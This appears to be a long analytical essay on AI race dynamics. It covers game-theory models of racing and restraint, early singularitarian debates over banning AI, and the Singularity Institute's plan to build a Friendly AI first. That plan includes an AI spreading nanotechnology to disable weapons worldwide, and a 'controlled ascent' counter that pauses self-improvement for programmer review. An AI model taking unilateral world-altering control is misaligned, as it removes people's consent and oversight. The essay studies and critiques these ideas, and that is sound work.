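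Fudenberg and Koh find that whether companies race depends on the level of risk. When risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, a permanent race is not stable, because a company gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels, both a race and a joint slowdown are stable. In one example from this range, a company with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The company races too, because slowing down until the rival catches up would earn it less than racing from the start, though only 1.5 per cent less. It would slow down if its rival would slow down in return.

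Waiting is attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they assume that safety research continues during a pause and that both companies know how far it has progressed. Without that progress, a pause would only postpone the same risk. They find that faster safety research makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing what rivals are doing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it harder to hold back if each can hide its progress for a while, because one that cheats can build up a lead before the other notices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing about rivals makes a disaster more likely. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use the knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other and respond, so each knows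 that cheating would start a race. This seems closer to how real companies work, since they release new AI models every few months and can change their plans in between. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

### One defector may be enough

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the pessimists a good reply to this, arguing that even an enormous disaster will not deter a race, because the loss falls on everyone and cancels out when each side compares its options. In the two-player game, this is true only against a rival who is already racing. Racing then yields 6(1 − d) and holding back yields 2(1 − d), so racing is better however large d is. Against a rival who is holding back, the loss doesn't cancel, because the danger arises only if the other player races.

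A second racer might increase the danger, which would weaken the pessimists' case, but the increase would have to be large to make staying out the better choice. If the chance of disaster is 60 per cent with one racer, joining is still better unless the chance with two exceeds 87 per cent.

One confident developer is also enough to spoil an agreement. Suppose one developer puts the probability of disaster at 0.6 and the other at 0.1. The second will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, its best reply is to race too, although it then expects a payoff of 2.4 instead of the 6 it could have had. The least worried developer effectively decides for both, which is a serious problem for AI because well-informed people disagree about the danger by far more than this. The problem doesn't arise in most of the models above because they assume that both sides see the same risk.

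Universal restraint becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows. If each of ten rivals is 95 per cent likely to hold back, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is 60 per cent. With twenty rivals it is 36 per cent, which is below the 44 per cent that a cautious developer needed in the two-player game at d = 0.6. However, this calculation applies only to rivals who could build the machine, and that group is small for now because advanced chips are expensive and few companies can make them.

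Another problem is cheating. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reproduces an argument by the commentator Hunter Ash against comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons as a deterrent and never use them. With superhuman AI, Ash writes, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action", so a country that discovers a rival's secret project after it has succeeded cannot retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, likewise expects any treaty to be unstable because a party could easily break out of it.

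An agreement can hold even if inspections sometimes miss cheating. Suppose that in the two-player game an inspector catches a secret racer with probability v, and that the other developer then joins the race in time to make it even. The cheater's expected payoff is 10(1 − d) if undetected and 6(1 − d) if caught, where d is the probability of disaster. When d is 0.1, cheating is worse than keeping the agreement once v is above 83 per cent. When d is 0.3, 36 per cent is enough. Without inspection, both cases would be prisoner's dilemmas.

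The weak point is detecting a secret project in time. If a few months' lead is decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, inspectors have to find the project within weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to report on models before release. This would shorten the delay for companies that let them in, but it would not uncover a laboratory that nobody knew about.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) point out that racing also makes opponents more likely to race. If a developer speeds up in case a rival is cheating on an agreement, the rival has the same reason to speed up, even though it may have been keeping to the agreement. If both then race, each will have evidence that the other was never going to stop.

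## Why early singularitarians rejected bans and relinquishment

In 1993, Vinge dismissed a ban on AI as futile. By the end of the decade, many members of the Extropian mailing list expected one new technology to save the world and another to destroy it, so they had an obvious reason to ask governments to slow the dangerous one down. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and others thought asking for this would make things worse. Some of their reasons were good, but Yudkowsky's case in particular depended on computers continuing to improve while governments tried to stop AI.

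### The nuclear precedent

Edwin Evans, a member of the list, said he would not object if governments banned the development of assemblers, the machines central to Drexler's nanotechnology. He thought a ban by Japan and a few other countries might postpone a disaster, because such work took a lot of money and organisation. He also thought regulation would become harder and more dangerous the later it came.

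Yudkowsky quoted this and disagreed in *Principle of Nonsuppression* (1 September 1999). He feared a nanotechnology war, so he had as much reason as anybody to want the technology delayed, but he saw two problems with trying to delay it. People who feared different technologies might sabotage each other until one of the disasters happened anyway. A ban might also leave nanotechnology to a country like Iraq, or force an AI project to work in secret, where nobody outside could supervise it or correct its mistakes. He was "still running the numbers" and not yet sure.

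Den Otter replied, "How defeatist", and said that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea, without which people would probably not be alive. Den Otter did not expect a real ban, because too much money was at stake, but thought a frightened government might tighten security around research projects, which would buy some time.

In his answer, Yudkowsky narrowed his claim. He said that suppressing the *creation* of a technology did more harm than good, but that he fully supported suppressing its *proliferation* once somebody had it. If the American company Zyvex developed nanotechnology first, he wanted it to conquer the world immediately so that nobody else could get the technology. Another member replied that the scariest thing about the future was people who wanted to take over the world to protect themselves from "bad guys", and named both Yudkowsky and den Otter.

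Yudkowsky's distinction between nuclear weapons and AI is still useful. Keeping nuclear weapons to a few countries does a lot of good, because the danger depends on how many countries have them. But if a single superhuman AI is enough to determine the future, stopping everyone except the first builder achieves very little.

Robert Bradbury gave another reason to doubt the nuclear comparison. Uranium mines and separation plants are large and fairly easy to observe, while biotechnology and nanotechnology can work on a very small scale. In 1999 nobody knew whether AI would be more like uranium processing or more like these small-scale technologies. The largest AI projects of 2026 use enormous data centres, so in size and visibility they are more like uranium plants.

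### Four reasons for Nonsuppression

Yudkowsky (2000) went on to make Nonsuppression a principle of the movement. *The Singularitarian Principles* lists it among the beliefs typical of Singularitarians, though not among those that define one. He admits that the movement grew out of libertarian science fiction and anarcho-capitalism, whose followers strongly dislike attempts to suppress technology. "But an intellectual heritage isn't an argument", he writes, and gives four reasons for the principle.

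The pragmatic reason is that a ban in the Western democracies would leave nanotechnology to rogue states and terrorists. He says, for example, that refusing to develop nuclear weapons could have handed victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin. This example is weaker than it looks. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and the American project helped the Soviet one, whose scientists worked partly from stolen American designs.

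Yudkowsky's second reason is a prisoner's dilemma among enthusiasts. For every person who thinks AI will save the world and nanotechnology will destroy it, there is probably someone who thinks the reverse. If they all try to suppress each other's work, they will waste their efforts and leave matters to people with less foresight. He therefore wanted rivals to leave each other alone, even though each thought the other's project might kill everyone. He did not think governments were capable of similar restraint over AI. Restraint may well be easier in a small community whose members know each other, but he does not make that argument.

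The third reason is that regulating one technology leads to regulating others. Anyone who persuaded Congress to regulate nanotechnology would also draw its attention to AI, and a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would turn into a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". This prediction may be sound, but it counts against regulation only if one already wants AI to go ahead.

The last reason is ethical. He argues that people cannot trust themselves to know which technologies the future needs, and that AI might turn out to depend on hardware that only nanotechnology can provide. Suppressing technologies, he writes, is like trying to "steer a car by shooting out the tires". But the same distrust of human judgement is also a reason not to rely on it when building a superhuman AI.

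The principle allows for self-defence, so a Singularitarian may oppose anyone who first tries to suppress their work. In his plan from the same period, Yudkowsky also told supporters to be prepared to resist AI regulation, and to avoid it if it passed, though he thought a complete and enforceable American ban unlikely. His prediction that somebody would get around a ban was therefore partly about his own movement. In the 1999 thread, Clint O'Dell had similarly predicted that underground societies would form, because people like the list's members would not let anyone take away their freedom and immortality.

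### Bill Joy's proposal

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the dispute to a much wider public in April 2000 with *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in *Wired* (Joy, 2000). He recalled a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil that persuaded him that intelligent robots might arrive soon. Joy had designed microprocessors and had expected their progress to reach physical limits in about 2010, but recent work on molecular electronics had convinced him that it could continue for another thirty years, making the computers of 2030 a million times as powerful as the PCs of 2000. He agreed that this would be enough for the machines that Kurzweil and Moravec described, but not that people had to build them.

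Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but individuals or small groups would be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a tiny machine could copy itself, and intelligent robots might build improved versions of themselves until they displaced people. Companies were developing all three for profit, which made the technologies harder to control than weapons from government laboratories.

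Bill Joy considered two ways to escape the dangers of new technologies. Leaving Earth would abandon most people, and the dangers might follow those who left. Defensive shields, such as Drexler's proposed nanotechnological immune system for the planet, might be as dangerous as what they were meant to stop. Joy concluded that the only realistic option was relinquishment, which meant restricting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

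Bill Joy's main precedent for relinquishment was the American decision to stop developing biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by the international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He treated nuclear weapons as a warning. The physicists at Los Alamos kept working after Germany surrendered, and a 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy failed, which led to an arms race.

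Joy acknowledged that relinquishment would be difficult. Inspectors would need access to private companies as well as military sites, on an unprecedented scale, which would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He proposed new protections for intellectual property and a code of conduct under which scientists would report violations. He did not say which parts of AI research should stop, or what to do about a country that refused.

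The precedent has a serious flaw, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and secretly went on making biological weapons. Joy says the United States gave these weapons up because they would take enormous effort to create but others could then easily copy them. That reasoning is still a good answer to the "someone else will" argument, because if the leader does most of the hard work for its rivals, stopping can delay the rivals too.

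### Kurzweil and the breadth of a ban

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers and noted that he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. They disagreed about what Kurzweil called the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how broad a ban should be.

Kurzweil rejected giving up all nanotechnology because engineers everywhere were making things smaller, in many separate projects with different aims, so there was no single effort to stop. He argued that abandoning technological progress would be "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations, and that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil added that stopping these technologies would take a worldwide totalitarian system, and that even this would probably fail.

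Kurzweil supported a narrow ban, taken from a guideline by Drexler's Foresight Institute, on machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. He also backed a ban that would require replicating machines to get their instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. He wanted regulatory oversight and computer-assisted police surveillance as well, so he was not against government control as such.

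Kurzweil's objection about driving work underground applies to narrow bans too. A terrorist who would ignore a ban on nanotechnology would also ignore a ban on self-replicating machines. In a letter to *Wired*, reproduced in the Extropian list post *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), Kurzweil replied that narrow relinquishment would not solve the problem by itself but would allow more time to develop defences. This is an advantage over a broad ban, which would also stop the people working on defences. So Kurzweil thought a delay could be worth having even if some people broke the rules.

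Vinge wrote to *Wired* too, calling granularity "a nice way to think about all this". He warned only against bans whose enforcers would have to keep the forbidden technology. The list member who reported these letters had expected readers to attack Joy and was disappointed that most of the 85 responses were favourable.

The philosopher Max More was much less accommodating in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero and compared partial relinquishment to unilateral disarmament. He expected careless developers to reject even Kurzweil's narrow rules, so he wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster. Like den Otter, he appealed to nuclear history, but he thought it showed that governments had failed to stop the weapons from spreading. Eight countries had them by then, so governments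 had not stopped the spread entirely, but that is a considerable success if they aimed only to keep the number small.

More also disagreed with Joy about values. Ageing and disease were already killing everyone, and delaying the technology would prolong that. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it might not be the right choice, because he found mere survival inadequate. Someone with these values would oppose even a ban that worked perfectly, so More's case against relinquishment did not depend on the claim that nobody could stop the technology.

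### The forces that Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Joy had made the same mistake as the enthusiasts. They called it tunnel vision, a focus on technology that hides the people and institutions around it, in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000). In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they wrote that the optimists and the pessimists shared the logic of technological determinism. Both groups predict social outcomes from the technology alone and then decide whether they like those outcomes.

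Their main example is nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech predicted that households would keep uranium for heat and light. In 1974 experts still expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had around 100. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and accidents had slowed the industry "to a crawl". Genetically modified food seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumer boycotts and European regulation changed its prospects within about a year. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then lost hundreds of millions after the maize contaminated other crops.

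These cases are better tests of restraint than wars and depressions, because people were deliberately trying to slow the technology. They are also counterexamples to the claim that a profitable technology must spread. But they show only that people can limit how widely a technology is used, not that they can prevent its invention. Nuclear reactors already existed when protesters and regulators held them back. If a technology could cause a catastrophe the first time it works, slowing its spread afterwards would be too late.

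Part of Brown and Duguid's argument was that society had plenty of time to respond, because they thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old. AI has since advanced faster than they expected, at least in language, but their argument about institutions does not depend on that forecast. They wrote that delay and hesitation are not necessarily bad, "particularly when speed is part of the problem", and that new technologies may require new institutions. Joy had warned people without saying much about how such institutions could respond. If his warning helped create them, it would help prevent the outcome he predicted.

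### Yudkowsky on regulation

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in June 2001. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, has separate sections on regulation and relinquishment.

He expected regulators to require the wrong things. Most proposals he had heard were for unbreakable rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and he thought an AI that researchers had to restrain by force was already a failure. A review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and it might do harm by imposing its ideas on the rest. He also doubted that a court could check compliance. An inspector could confirm that a nanotechnology device encrypts its blueprint, but could not easily confirm that programmers had avoided deceiving themselves about what they were teaching an AI. He compared such a requirement to a law that programmers must write well-organised code,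 which would produce code that only looked well organised.

This is a strong argument against writing a particular theory of safe AI into law, especially in 2001, when nobody had built anything like the systems in question. It is much weaker against rules that don't depend on such a theory, such as a limit on the size of computers or a requirement to report large projects.

He also assumed that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make an AI Friendly. By his own account, this protection would not last. Anyone able to build an AI on a 2001 PC would be so brilliant that they would probably understand Friendliness too. As computers improve, less able people can build an AI, but making it Friendly takes as much understanding as before. Regulators could then no longer rely on the leading projects to understand Friendliness.

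### No "we" to decide

Yudkowsky thought relinquishment was at least vaguely plausible for products such as genetically modified food, because it only had to keep them rare, whereas it would have to prevent anyone from developing AI or nanotechnology even once. Joy kept writing that "we" must give these technologies up. Yudkowsky replied that humanity lacks the unity this word implies, and that a united humanity could more easily end world hunger or make every nation a liberal democracy. He thought that, at most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Moore's law would still bring AI within reach of countries that refused, then factions, then "a lone hacker in a basement", and eventually make it possible to create an AI by accident.

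A ban on building the machine fails if one capable party breaks it, while efforts against hunger can do some good even if many countries do nothing. But ending hunger takes a lot of work in many places, and a ban needs agreement only among those who could build the machine. If there are few of them, they may be able to agree on a ban without agreeing on much else.

How soon the ability to build AI spreads from countries to a lone hacker depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Suppose the first AI needs a computer that costs $1 billion, and that prices halve every two years, roughly the pace he gives for single chips. The same computer would cost $10 million after 13 years, perhaps within the budget of a well-funded faction, and $10,000 after 33 years. Better software could shorten these times considerably. Even so, a ban might hold for a decade or more before smaller groups became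 a problem, if every government able to afford the first machine kept to it.

Yudkowsky's argument also depended on computing continuing to grow during the ban. He wrote that anyone who proposed a planetwide shift away from computers should first get rid of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. That is a good reason to doubt that governments could end computing, but he did not examine whether they could slow its growth or restrict only the largest machines. He had reason to know that the trend needed support, because he had worried in his earlier plan that chip makers might run short of customers.

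He concluded that a failed ban would do harm by ending open academic discussion of Friendly AI, hiding the remaining projects from the public and favouring groups that cared less about safety. He recommended speeding up what one favoured instead of trying to slow what one feared, and this became the Singularity Institute's strategy.

### "Until we're ready"

In an email exchange on 30 April 2001, Eugene Leitl asked for much less than permanent relinquishment. He thought building a powerful AI was a terrible idea even if a catastrophe was not certain, and he wanted people to "just hold the horses until we're ready".

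Yudkowsky said it was, unless Leitl could explain why slowing down would reduce the risk as thoroughly as Yudkowsky had explained why it would increase it. He thought people like Joy could not tolerate any risk to humanity's existence and would therefore choose a 1 per cent chance of complete safety and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk over a definite 20 per cent risk. The first option would be a very bad choice because its total risk is 59.4 per cent.

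The arithmetic is right, but he made up the numbers. If a successful ban removes the risk completely, as in his example, an attempt is worthwhile when

chance of success > 1 − (risk without a ban ÷ risk if the ban fails)

| Risk without a ban | Risk if the ban fails | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 78% |
| 20% | 60% | 67% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% |

The first row uses figures from *Creating Friendly AI*, and the second uses figures from the email. In the last row, the risk without a ban is 50 per cent, close to the coin flip that Yudkowsky had accepted in August 1999. Whether to attempt a ban depends heavily on how much a failed ban would increase the risk. Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect some increase, but no method for estimating that the risk would triple.

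Leitl was also asking for a delay, which could be useful without permanently removing the risk. Yudkowsky thought a delay had no value, for several reasons. In *The Singularitarian Principles* he wrote that it would leave humanity with the same basic choice, since somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence. Meanwhile, people who might have lived to see the Singularity would die of old age. All four of his grandparents were still alive, and he wanted them to go on living.

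He put the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. If a successful AI would end death, as he hoped, a year's delay would mean about 55 million preventable deaths, a serious loss but only about 0.9 per cent of the six billion people then alive. Even someone who ignored future generations should have accepted that delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one percentage point.

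Yudkowsky's better argument was that delay would increase the danger. If governments slowed AI research while computers kept improving, AI would become easier to build without becoming any easier to make Friendly. Slowing AI would also give nanotechnology more time to arrive first. Both problems would shrink if governments slowed chips and nanotechnology as well, but he thought slowing chips was impossible, and his principle of Nonsuppression ruled out asking governments to slow nanotechnology.

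When another member asked what "ready" meant, Leitl replied that he wanted to reduce the world's vulnerability. He also thought that hardware was improving faster than software, which made him fear that AI would emerge suddenly. This was not the detailed case that Yudkowsky had demanded. Yudkowsky himself supplied part of one in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he wrote that he expected to improve his theory of Friendliness "with time and experience".

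## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a benevolent AI first

Someone who believes that nobody can stop superhuman AI can still try to influence who builds it and what goals it has. Yudkowsky proposed to build it himself, with as much help as he could attract. On New Year's Day 2000, he announced in *SITE*, a message to the Extropian list, that his plan for doing so, *The Plan to Singularity*, was on the web (Yudkowsky, 2000).

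### An industry first, then a mind

Yudkowsky defined success as having at least one mind greater than a human's with enough power to prevent a catastrophe, and failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. He planned to succeed by building a seed AI, a program that starts out less capable than a person and improves its own design until it surpasses people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build, so he wanted other people to write most of it. The core of the AI, which he called Aicore, would be open source like Linux, so anyone could use and improve it. A new programming language called Flare would come first, because it was easier to explain and would attract volunteers. To interest businesses, he would offer the AI as a programmer's assistant that found bugs and cut the cost of writing software.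 By his estimate, information technology made up half of American capital spending, so even a modest saving would be worth a lot. Companies would add skills for their own fields, such as cash-flow analysis, and some of their improvements would go back into the shared system.

The Institute would build the seed AI only after that. Its researchers would take the best version of Aicore, explain to it how and why each of its parts worked, and give it the goal of thinking better. Once it showed real promise, they would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, spending perhaps a couple of million dollars. Yudkowsky expected the AI to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it, and then to invent nanotechnology within days in a laboratory in the Institute's basement. Tiny machines would spread across the world, and the public would find out when there were enough to disable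 nuclear weapons and stop riots.

The first budget was about $100,000, with $300,000 within reach so that the project could last three years. The money would pay one programmer to work on Flare and Yudkowsky to work on Aicore. He admitted that two programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity, but thought a small, properly funded project could grow. He allowed four years to win a substantial number of users and six more for everything else.

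One of his planning rules was to assume that at least one person in any large group will do whatever one is worried about. Applied to rival AI developers, this is the inevitability claim. He also applied it to publicity. He thought it would be safest if nobody outside a technology-minded minority heard about the Singularity, but "if we don't spread it, someone else will", which made the ethics of leaving ordinary people out "somewhat moot". The rule is sensible for designing a lock, since the designer should assume that a burglar will try the door, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because it treats anything somebody might do as certain and gives no indication of when they will do it.

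The open-source plan lasted eight months. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky marked large parts of it obsolete on 1 September 2000, five weeks after the Singularity Institute's founding. Under the new plan, a private team would design the seed AI in three stages, with the older plan as a fallback. When the Institute gained charitable status, it announced on the Foresight Institute's website that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the first AI to surpass humans.

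According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of an old encyclopedia article, the Flare project began in July 2001 and lapsed as the Institute gave more attention to making AI benevolent. In August 2001, the seed AI was still at a very early stage. Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Milestones for GISAI* that the first milestone was for its parts to work separately, and the second was for them to work together to produce a single thought that the programmers had worked out beforehand.

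The original plan for an open AI architecture and a worldwide industry would have trained thousands of people to build advanced AI and given them the code to start from. That makes sense if the main danger is nanotechnology and any AI is better than none, but much less sense if the main danger is a carelessly built AI, because more people could build one. Switching to a private team avoided this problem but left fewer people to find the team's mistakes.

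### The rule for choosing between futures

An appendix to the plan sets out how Yudkowsky thought such choices should be made, a skill he called "navigation". The navigator lists the possible futures, gives each a value, and estimates how likely each would be after a given action. The value of the action is then

value = sum over all futures of (probability of the future × value of the future)

and the best action is the one with the highest total. This is the standard rule of maximising expected value.

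In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. A second action has a 20 per cent chance of leading to war and a 45 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. Suppose war counts as −1, the Singularity as +1 and anything else as zero.

| | War | Singularity | Neither | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
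| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

Action 2 is better even though it makes the Singularity less likely, because it reduces the chance of war by twice as much. It would still be better as long as the war was more than half as bad as the Singularity was good.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never done this arithmetic. He thought it was enough to get the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten, and said that if small changes in the estimates changed the advice, this was the wrong method to use. His own example fails that test, because the two actions would tie if the chance of war after action 1 were 25 per cent instead of 30.

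He drew several rules of thumb from the formula, chiefly that an action matters only to the extent that it changes the probabilities. He used this rule to argue against infighting, saying that if supporters of uploading sabotaged AI projects, both routes would become less likely and war more likely.

The formula itself has nothing against delay. The column headed "Neither" covers worlds in which neither the war nor the Singularity has happened yet, and the calculation gives them no value. Suppose a third action would slow both technologies, leaving a 10 per cent chance of war, a 30 per cent chance of the Singularity and a 60 per cent chance of neither. These figures are invented, like Yudkowsky's. If a world with neither is worth q, the values are

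action 2: 0.25 + 0.35q

action 3: 0.20 + 0.60q

and slowing down is better once q is above 0.2. Since Yudkowsky thought such a world could only be temporary, q depends on how it fares later. It is 0.2 if people eventually face a 60 per cent chance of the Singularity and a 40 per cent chance of war. If the extra time would improve their odds beyond that, his rule recommends slowing down.

But he had already ruled out slowing nanotechnology, so no estimate of the probabilities could have led him to recommend delay. Another of his maxims was "Attempting to suppress a technology only inflicts more damage." In case nanotechnology arrived first, he suggested survival stations in space, designs for an AI that would make up for its stupidity with enormous computing power, and archives from which survivors of a nuclear war could relearn AI.

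### Why AI had to come before nanotechnology

By June 2001 Yudkowsky was using the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are reliably benevolent and remain so as it improves itself. In section 6.1 of *Creating Friendly AI*, he gave a more careful argument for building one soon. He started from the premise that society never goes back twenty years, or even stands still, so people can choose only between ways of moving forward.

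Among the dangerous technologies he expected, only AI could have a conscience. A Friendly AI working as a nanotechnology researcher could help develop defences and refuse to work on weapons. A more powerful one might remove the danger altogether. Nanotechnology would do less to make AI safe, however well people managed it. He also thought AI was the safer of the two, but called this logically irrelevant, because the order of development should depend on how much each technology could help make the other safe.

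This is a good argument, and a little algebra shows what it needs. Let a₁ be the chance that an AI built early turns out Friendly, a₂ the chance for one built later, and n the chance that humanity survives nanotechnology without an AI's help. If a Friendly AI would take care of nanotechnology, then the chance of surviving both is

AI first: a₁

nanotechnology first: n × a₂

If waiting does not change the AI's chance of being Friendly, so that a₁ and a₂ are equal, it is always better to face AI first, because humanity then never has to survive nanotechnology unaided. If waiting improves the AI's chance, the answer depends on n. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* reports that in 1999 Yudkowsky put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology at 70 per cent or more, so his n was at most 0.3. On that estimate, an early AI with a 50 per cent chance of being Friendly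 would be the better choice even if a later one were certain to be Friendly. But someone who thought humanity had a 95 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology should prefer to wait if that would raise the AI's chance of being Friendly from 50 per cent to anything above 53.

### More computing power and no more wisdom

Yudkowsky denied that waiting would improve the odds. He pictured the intelligence a researcher needs to build an AI as a line that falls as computers improve, rather than picturing computing power as a rising curve. Below the line is a row of peaks, one for each AI project, whose heights show how capable the researchers are. AI arrives when the line reaches the tallest peak.

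He thought that creating an AI would take less intelligence as computers became more powerful. Somebody might do it by accident, he expected, once a single machine was a thousand times as powerful as a brain, or a global network was a million times as powerful. The intelligence needed to make an AI Friendly would not fall in the same way. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was shortly after computers first became powerful enough for any AI, and that nobody should slow work on Friendly AI relative to computing.

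The picture is more helpful than a single date on a curve because it allows for researchers as well as machines. But it leaves out that people can get better at solving a problem even if the problem stays equally hard. Removing an appendix safely takes as much knowledge as it did in 1800, but surgeons now have that knowledge. If researchers learn about Friendliness faster than computing makes AI easy to build, waiting improves the odds. Yudkowsky's own paper was an attempt to add to what they know. His case against delay therefore assumes both that nobody can halt Moore's law and that understanding of Friendliness will grow too slowly to keep up with it.

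### The price of friendliness

A careful project also has to finish before the careless ones. Yudkowsky predicted that even a team in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. A rival that skipped this work would save so little time that differences in funding or talent would matter more.

Suppose the rest of the AI takes 100 programmer-years. The table shows how the careful project's handicap depends on his estimate.

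| Work on Friendliness | Total for the careful project | Staff it needs to finish level with ten careless rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 programmer-years | 110 | 11 |
| 50 programmer-years | 150 | 15 |
| 100 programmer-years | 200 | 20 |
| 500 programmer-years | 600 | 60 |

In the first row, the Institute could hope to win with slightly better people. In the last, it would need six times the staff of a rival that did not take the same care, and it began with a budget for two programmers. The table's assumption that extra staff can always speed up the work also favors the careful team, because ten people won't necessarily reach an insight ten times as fast as one.

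The estimate covers writing code once somebody knows what to write. Yudkowsky said in the same passage that Friendly AI might need great depth of understanding, even compared with creating an AI. So someone without the theory might work endlessly on a project that would take little effort with it. In 2001 he believed he had most of the theory.

He named one exception. With a great deal of spare computing power, a project could breed an AI by directed evolution, in which a computer produces and tests huge numbers of variants, instead of designing it by hand. Friendliness would then be harder to achieve and would take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped it would finish first. Humanity might survive ten leading projects, he wrote, but not a hundred. If each project is independently 99 per cent likely to do the work properly, the chance that all of them do is 90 per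 cent with ten projects and 37 per cent with a hundred.

This exception has turned out to matter more than the rule, because developers make today's large AI models by training them, an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well. Training is closer to directed evolution than to the hand-built design on which Yudkowsky based his estimate.

Competition also limited how carefully the Institute could proceed at the end. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a "controlled ascent", in which the AI holds back its own improvement so that its programmers can keep up. In one version, a counter records the changes that nobody has checked. At 50,000 the AI stops trying to grow and calls the programmers, and at 51,000 it goes into stasis until they come. Yet Yudkowsky wanted any such ascent to be fast, and even faster if rivals were close behind, so that the project would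 not lose its lead. A team two weeks ahead would have less than two weeks for its checks, even if it found something worrying.

If making an AI Friendly puts a project at a large disadvantage, the plan to build first loses most of its appeal. The careful team will probably come second, and until then its work adds to the pressure on other teams to move quickly. It would be more sensible to slow the careless projects down, but Yudkowsky thought this was impossible. Vinge expected in 1993 that a safe machine would be less able than one without restrictions, so this possibility was foreseeable.

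Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has argued against the Institute's plan since 2004, thinks the plan was bad even if Friendliness is easy. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) discusses the plan as it stood around 2013, but most of its objections also apply to the 2001 version. Dai argues that a small team could not be confident that it had found every hidden problem. A cautious team would therefore never have dared to switch the AI on, making the project pointless, and switching it on anyway would have been reckless. Success would also have given a few people enormous power, which most of the world would not have agreed to had it known.

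One reply to Dai, written partly as devil's advocate, accepts that these faults are serious but calls them unavoidable. It argues that somebody will build the machine eventually, and that a large international project would also have to guess at ethics, overlook hidden problems and put the whole world at risk. Another reply fairly points out that listing a plan's faults proves little without a better plan. Both defences, however, assume that the machine is inevitable. If people could delay it long enough to check it properly, there would be a better plan, and Dai had proposed delaying AI while finding ways to raise human intelligence.

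### Selective support

Yudkowsky called speeding up the technology one favours "selective support". Its advantage over a ban is that it needs no minimum level of political power. A campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough votes, but each extra donor or programmer helps a project a little. The Institute applied the method by starting its own project, urging other AI projects to adopt its approach to Friendliness, and spreading the theory as widely as it could. The earlier plan applied the same idea modestly to the economy, favouring educational AI and advising against speeding up applications that would put many people out of work at once.

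Selective support and restraint can both make the preferred technology arrive first, but selective support does so by shortening the time to prepare for it. Yudkowsky's dates put nanotechnology in 2010 and AI in 2020. Speeding up AI or slowing nanotechnology by a little over ten years would put AI first. Speeding up AI would leave people less than ten years to learn how to make an AI Friendly, while slowing nanotechnology would leave them about twenty.

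The method also works badly when what its supporters want to encourage is nearly the same as what they fear. Yudkowsky counted public enthusiasm for AI as an advantage because it would help AI overtake nanotechnology, but it would also help careless AI projects. To help only the careful ones, supporters would have to promote ideas that made an AI safer without making it easier to build, and a theory of how to design a self-improving mind could easily do both.

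### Bostrom's more general versions

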